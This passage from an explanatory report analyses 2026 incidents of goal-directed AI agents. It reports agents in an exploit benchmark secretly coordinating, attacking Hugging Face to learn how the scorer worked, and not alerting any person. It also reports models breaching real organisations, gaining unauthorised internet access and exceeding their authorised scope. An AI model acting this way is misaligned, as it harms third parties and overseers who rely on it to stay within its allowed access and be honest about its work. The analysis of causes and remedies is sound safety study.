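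Arghal and colleagues also decoded the model's internal activity. They recovered a rough map of the model's position and the goal, along with plans several moves long. After the model had reasoned about its next step, the activity contained less information about the map and more about the next move. These results show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which researchers intervene on a model and check whether the text it then writes matches the intended sub-goal.

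On longer tasks, a common failure is goal drift, in which an agent gradually departs from its assignment. According to *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), agents drift more often by failing to do something than by doing the wrong thing. For example, an invoice agent told to stop charging late fees might add no new fees but leave the old ones on customers' accounts. An agent may also start to treat whatever fills its context as normal, including distractions and conflicting goals, and lose track of the instructions at the beginning.

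Drift is hard to catch because each action looks plausible when the agent takes it. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that having a plan doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow it, and that a final check may find the problem only after much wasted work. It proposes training a second agent to notice and correct drift while the first agent works.

The 2025 tests of goal drift are only limited evidence that agents wouldn't resist cancellation. They involved small models or short tasks, and drift is a failure to keep an assigned goal, which doesn't rule out persistence towards another one. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents spent days pursuing a goal other than the one they had been assigned.

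### Seven hundred agents and a scorer

That month OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified weakness. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents had worked out a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents that first looked for ways to cheat had usually received a task that was impossible because of a mistake in the exercise.

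METR's investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Early accounts, such as Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, had described them as stealing the answers. According to METR, the agents had already worked out, within hours, how to produce correct answers without solving anything. They considered these answers useless because they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify an answer they had obtained improperly. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how answers were obtained, so the agents could have got full marks with the ones they already had.

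METR had AI agents read the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and list each one's apparent reasons for joining. Most appeared to have several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
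| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were supposed to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR's staff didn't have time to check these classifications closely. They also relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, although it was one of the models that took part in the attack. They saw no sign that it misled them, but acknowledged that this would have been hard to detect.

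The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. In the transcripts METR examined on this point, no agent concluded that the task allowed it. One agent justified continuing by writing, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one refused to take part. Of all the agents whose transcripts METR searched, no more than six considered alerting a person, and none alerted anyone.

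Many agents also took risks for the group by volunteering for experiments that could reveal something about the scorer but would probably make them fail their own tasks. One agent with a large budget left agreed to end its run early, reasoning that its own chances were already poor. But another abandoned an experiment because it thought the risk to its task outweighed the benefit to the others.

The agents in the attack were goal-directed by the test that Kenton and colleagues proposed, because their beliefs about what the scorer would accept changed what they did. They were also extremely persistent, while the agents that wrote AI papers for the Princeton researchers soon lowered their aims. The models were different, and OpenAI called the main one in the attack "highly persistent", but the tasks may also explain the difference. An exercise with an automatic pass mark resembles reinforcement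 learning much more closely than an open research question does.

### The other cases of 2026

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during security evaluations that staff had set up incorrectly. Some of the breaches dated back to April. The models involved were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic had used only internally.

The UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs, all in the same 10 runs. Had the actions been scattered at random, they would have occurred in about 18 runs. Something about particular runs, such as an obstacle or an early decision, seems to make repeated violations likely. A firm that sees an agent overstep once should probably stop that run instead of treating the action as an isolated slip.

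OpenAI had two more cases in September. One of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access during training, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is a serious fault in a remote worker, because the job requires access to things it must leave alone.

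### Overlearning, broader goals or faulty tests?

These cases have at least three possible explanations. Training may have rewarded passing tests so heavily that agents try to pass by any means. The agents may have acquired broader goals, such as gaining access and helping each other. Or the developers may have set up faulty tests, in which case almost any capable system would have gone wrong. A developer could run experiments to distinguish between these explanations.

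| Experiment | Overlearned task completion | Broader goals | Faulty tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the impossible task with a solvable one | Agents solve it and mostly leave other systems alone | Agents still collect access and tools | Agents solve it and leave other systems alone |
| Keep the impossible task, but state the limits clearly and provide an easy way to report the fault | Many agents still try to get a pass | Many agents still try to extend their access | Agents report the fault |
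| Award a pass and let the agents keep running | Agents stop | Agents carry on with their projects | Agents stop |

METR couldn't run experiments like these on the main model because OpenAI had withdrawn it, so the explanations have to be judged on what happened.

#### Overlearned task completion

Overlearning best explains the agents' behavior. Nearly all the agents that METR sampled were interested in the scorer, and the cheating usually started with agents whose tasks were impossible. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had described another impossible task, in biology, where an agent also broke out of its containment and cheated. This suggests that being stuck mattered more than working on computer security. OpenAI also reported that some training runs had rewarded attempts to escape containment, and that using a similar improvised message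 board had probably helped agents in training.

Patel asked why an agent would try to score well in an evaluation, when only training changes the model. Cotra replied that customers would have no use for a model that tried hard only when it thought it was in training, so the developer would train another. Developers therefore select models that keep trying after training ends. The July agents behaved much as if they had learned to do whatever gets the best score, which was one of the habits learned in the previous section's made-up example of a training run.

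#### Broader goals

Some of what the agents did is harder to explain as an attempt to pass a test. Two-thirds of the sampled agents sought shared infrastructure or credentials, often without a clear idea of how these would help. According to Cotra, agents worked hard to get better internet access because it might be generally useful to the group. Bostrom predicted this sort of behaviour in his list of instrumental aims. Cotra also recalled that a typical case of cheating a year earlier was over in minutes, whereas the July projects ran for days and some might have needed weeks.

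She thought the agents combined habits that training had directly rewarded with a general ability to plan. Training could not have rewarded the attack itself, because nothing like it had happened there. The agents must have planned it, much as people with ordinary instincts can plan a political career.

Even so, the agents could have done most of the planning just to pass the test. The message board's main projects were meant to find a way of cheating that would work for everyone, so an agent that contributed might also benefit. The agents' willingness to help others may also have come from training, since OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate through an approved tool. But some agents gave up their own chances of passing to help the group, which is the best evidence here that some were pursuing more than a pass on their own task.

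None of these cases by itself shows a goal that lasts across unrelated tasks. The July agents had different exercises, but the exercises all came from the same benchmark, and the agents thought the same scorer would mark them. Some agents handed their notes to successors before their time ran out, and the successors continued the projects, but they were trying to pass the same benchmark. To show a lasting goal, a researcher would have to find agents still working on the project after receiving an unrelated job, such as collecting invoices. METR did not investigate whether the July attack was part of a broader pattern.

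#### Faulty tests

The developers made mistakes and bear some of the blame for what their agents did. The impossible exercises were unintended, Anthropic's evaluations were misconfigured, and a configuration error gave OpenAI's research model internet access in September.

But configuration errors explain how the agents were able to attack more than why they did. Faulty tests would almost fully explain the July attack if the agents had thought that Hugging Face was part of the exercise, but the written reasoning of many agents shows that they did not think so. Configuration errors may better explain Anthropic's cases, depending on whether the models could tell that they had reached real organisations.

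Overlearning therefore seems the best explanation of the July attack, with faulty tests providing the opportunity. This is only partly reassuring, because nobody assigned the agents the goal of passing without solving the task, so in a narrow sense they reached the third grade of goal-directedness. They also sought access and resources to serve that goal, as the last link in the inference predicts, without needing the broad goals that the fourth link supposes.

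For an employer, the manager who reviews the work is the nearest equivalent to the scorer. A receivables agent with the same habit might falsely record an uncollectable debt as paid.

### Pauses measured in weeks

OpenAI changed its training plans twice. In August it paused some frontier training and moved resources towards safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). OpenAI described this as a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. It stopped training its most capable models again after the internet access incident in September. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, and that OpenAI had moved to offline training environments.

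Training offline is a sensible precaution, but if training rewards agents for passing by any means, they may still learn the same habit and use it later, when a customer gives them internet access. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full inquiry into an incident should examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies address the causes. METR covered neither question in its six days at OpenAI.

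Anthropic's delay was longer. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to pace the development of frontier AI. In his essay, he proposed placing independent evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would too.

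On 30 November, Amodei announced in a second essay that Anthropic would postpone the first stage of training for its next flagship model from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress on security. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' capabilities to working on safety, monitoring and compliance, and more than 100 other employees were following.

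All these delays are short relative to the pace of progress. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, as Anthropic estimates, it grows by about 27% in six weeks and about 6% in 11 days. Anthropic's delay will probably have less effect than this, because its smaller research projects are continuing. The delay is still costly for a company that listed its shares on 19 November and has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing.

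Amodei also proposed stricter laws that would require companies to assess the risks before each new training run and before using a model internally, as well as before selling it. This would be close to requiring a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, well before a product launch. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models, and a regulator could block the release of a dangerous one. A law would also bind Anthropic's rivals, so it would put the company at less of a disadvantage than slowing down alone.

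OpenAI's leaders agree with part of this. Altman and Greg Brockman responded to the second essay by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Altman had already told reporters in Congress that he "wouldn't use the word deceleration" but saw a need to pace development, according to posts relayed by Mowshowitz in *AI #179 Part 2*. He also called an employee petition for pacing very important and said he was open to mandatory testing before release, though the details would matter a lot.

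### The same products and the same date

OpenAI launched Dots, its always-on personal agents, the day after the press reported that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Dots run on the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that the safety findings affected which model OpenAI put into its agents, but not whether it sold agents with standing assignments. OpenAI also continued the Astra line. By November Epoch AI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra, and in early December OpenAI agreed to make its Astra models available to more developers and businesses, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

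The long-term goal didn't change either. In September 2026, less than two months after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI restated its aim of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic released Duet in October and repeated in its prospectus that it wanted Claude to work alone for long stretches. Either company could argue that a target 18 months away has room for a few weeks' delay. But a developer that had concluded from the events of July that long, unattended work was itself the problem would presumably have changed what it planned to build.

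The developers reply that the models they ship are better aligned than the ones that caused the incidents. This is partly convincing. Altman told reporters that the rogue model had been permanently deactivated, and companies test models so that they can find faults and withhold the models that have them. However, METR found that the agents in the July tests also included GPT-5.6 Sol, the publicly released model that had often cheated on METR's software tasks.

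The reply also covers only products. The July attack took place during OpenAI's internal testing, and the September incident during training. Releasing a safer model would not prevent incidents like these, but Amodei's proposal to assess the risks before training and internal use might.
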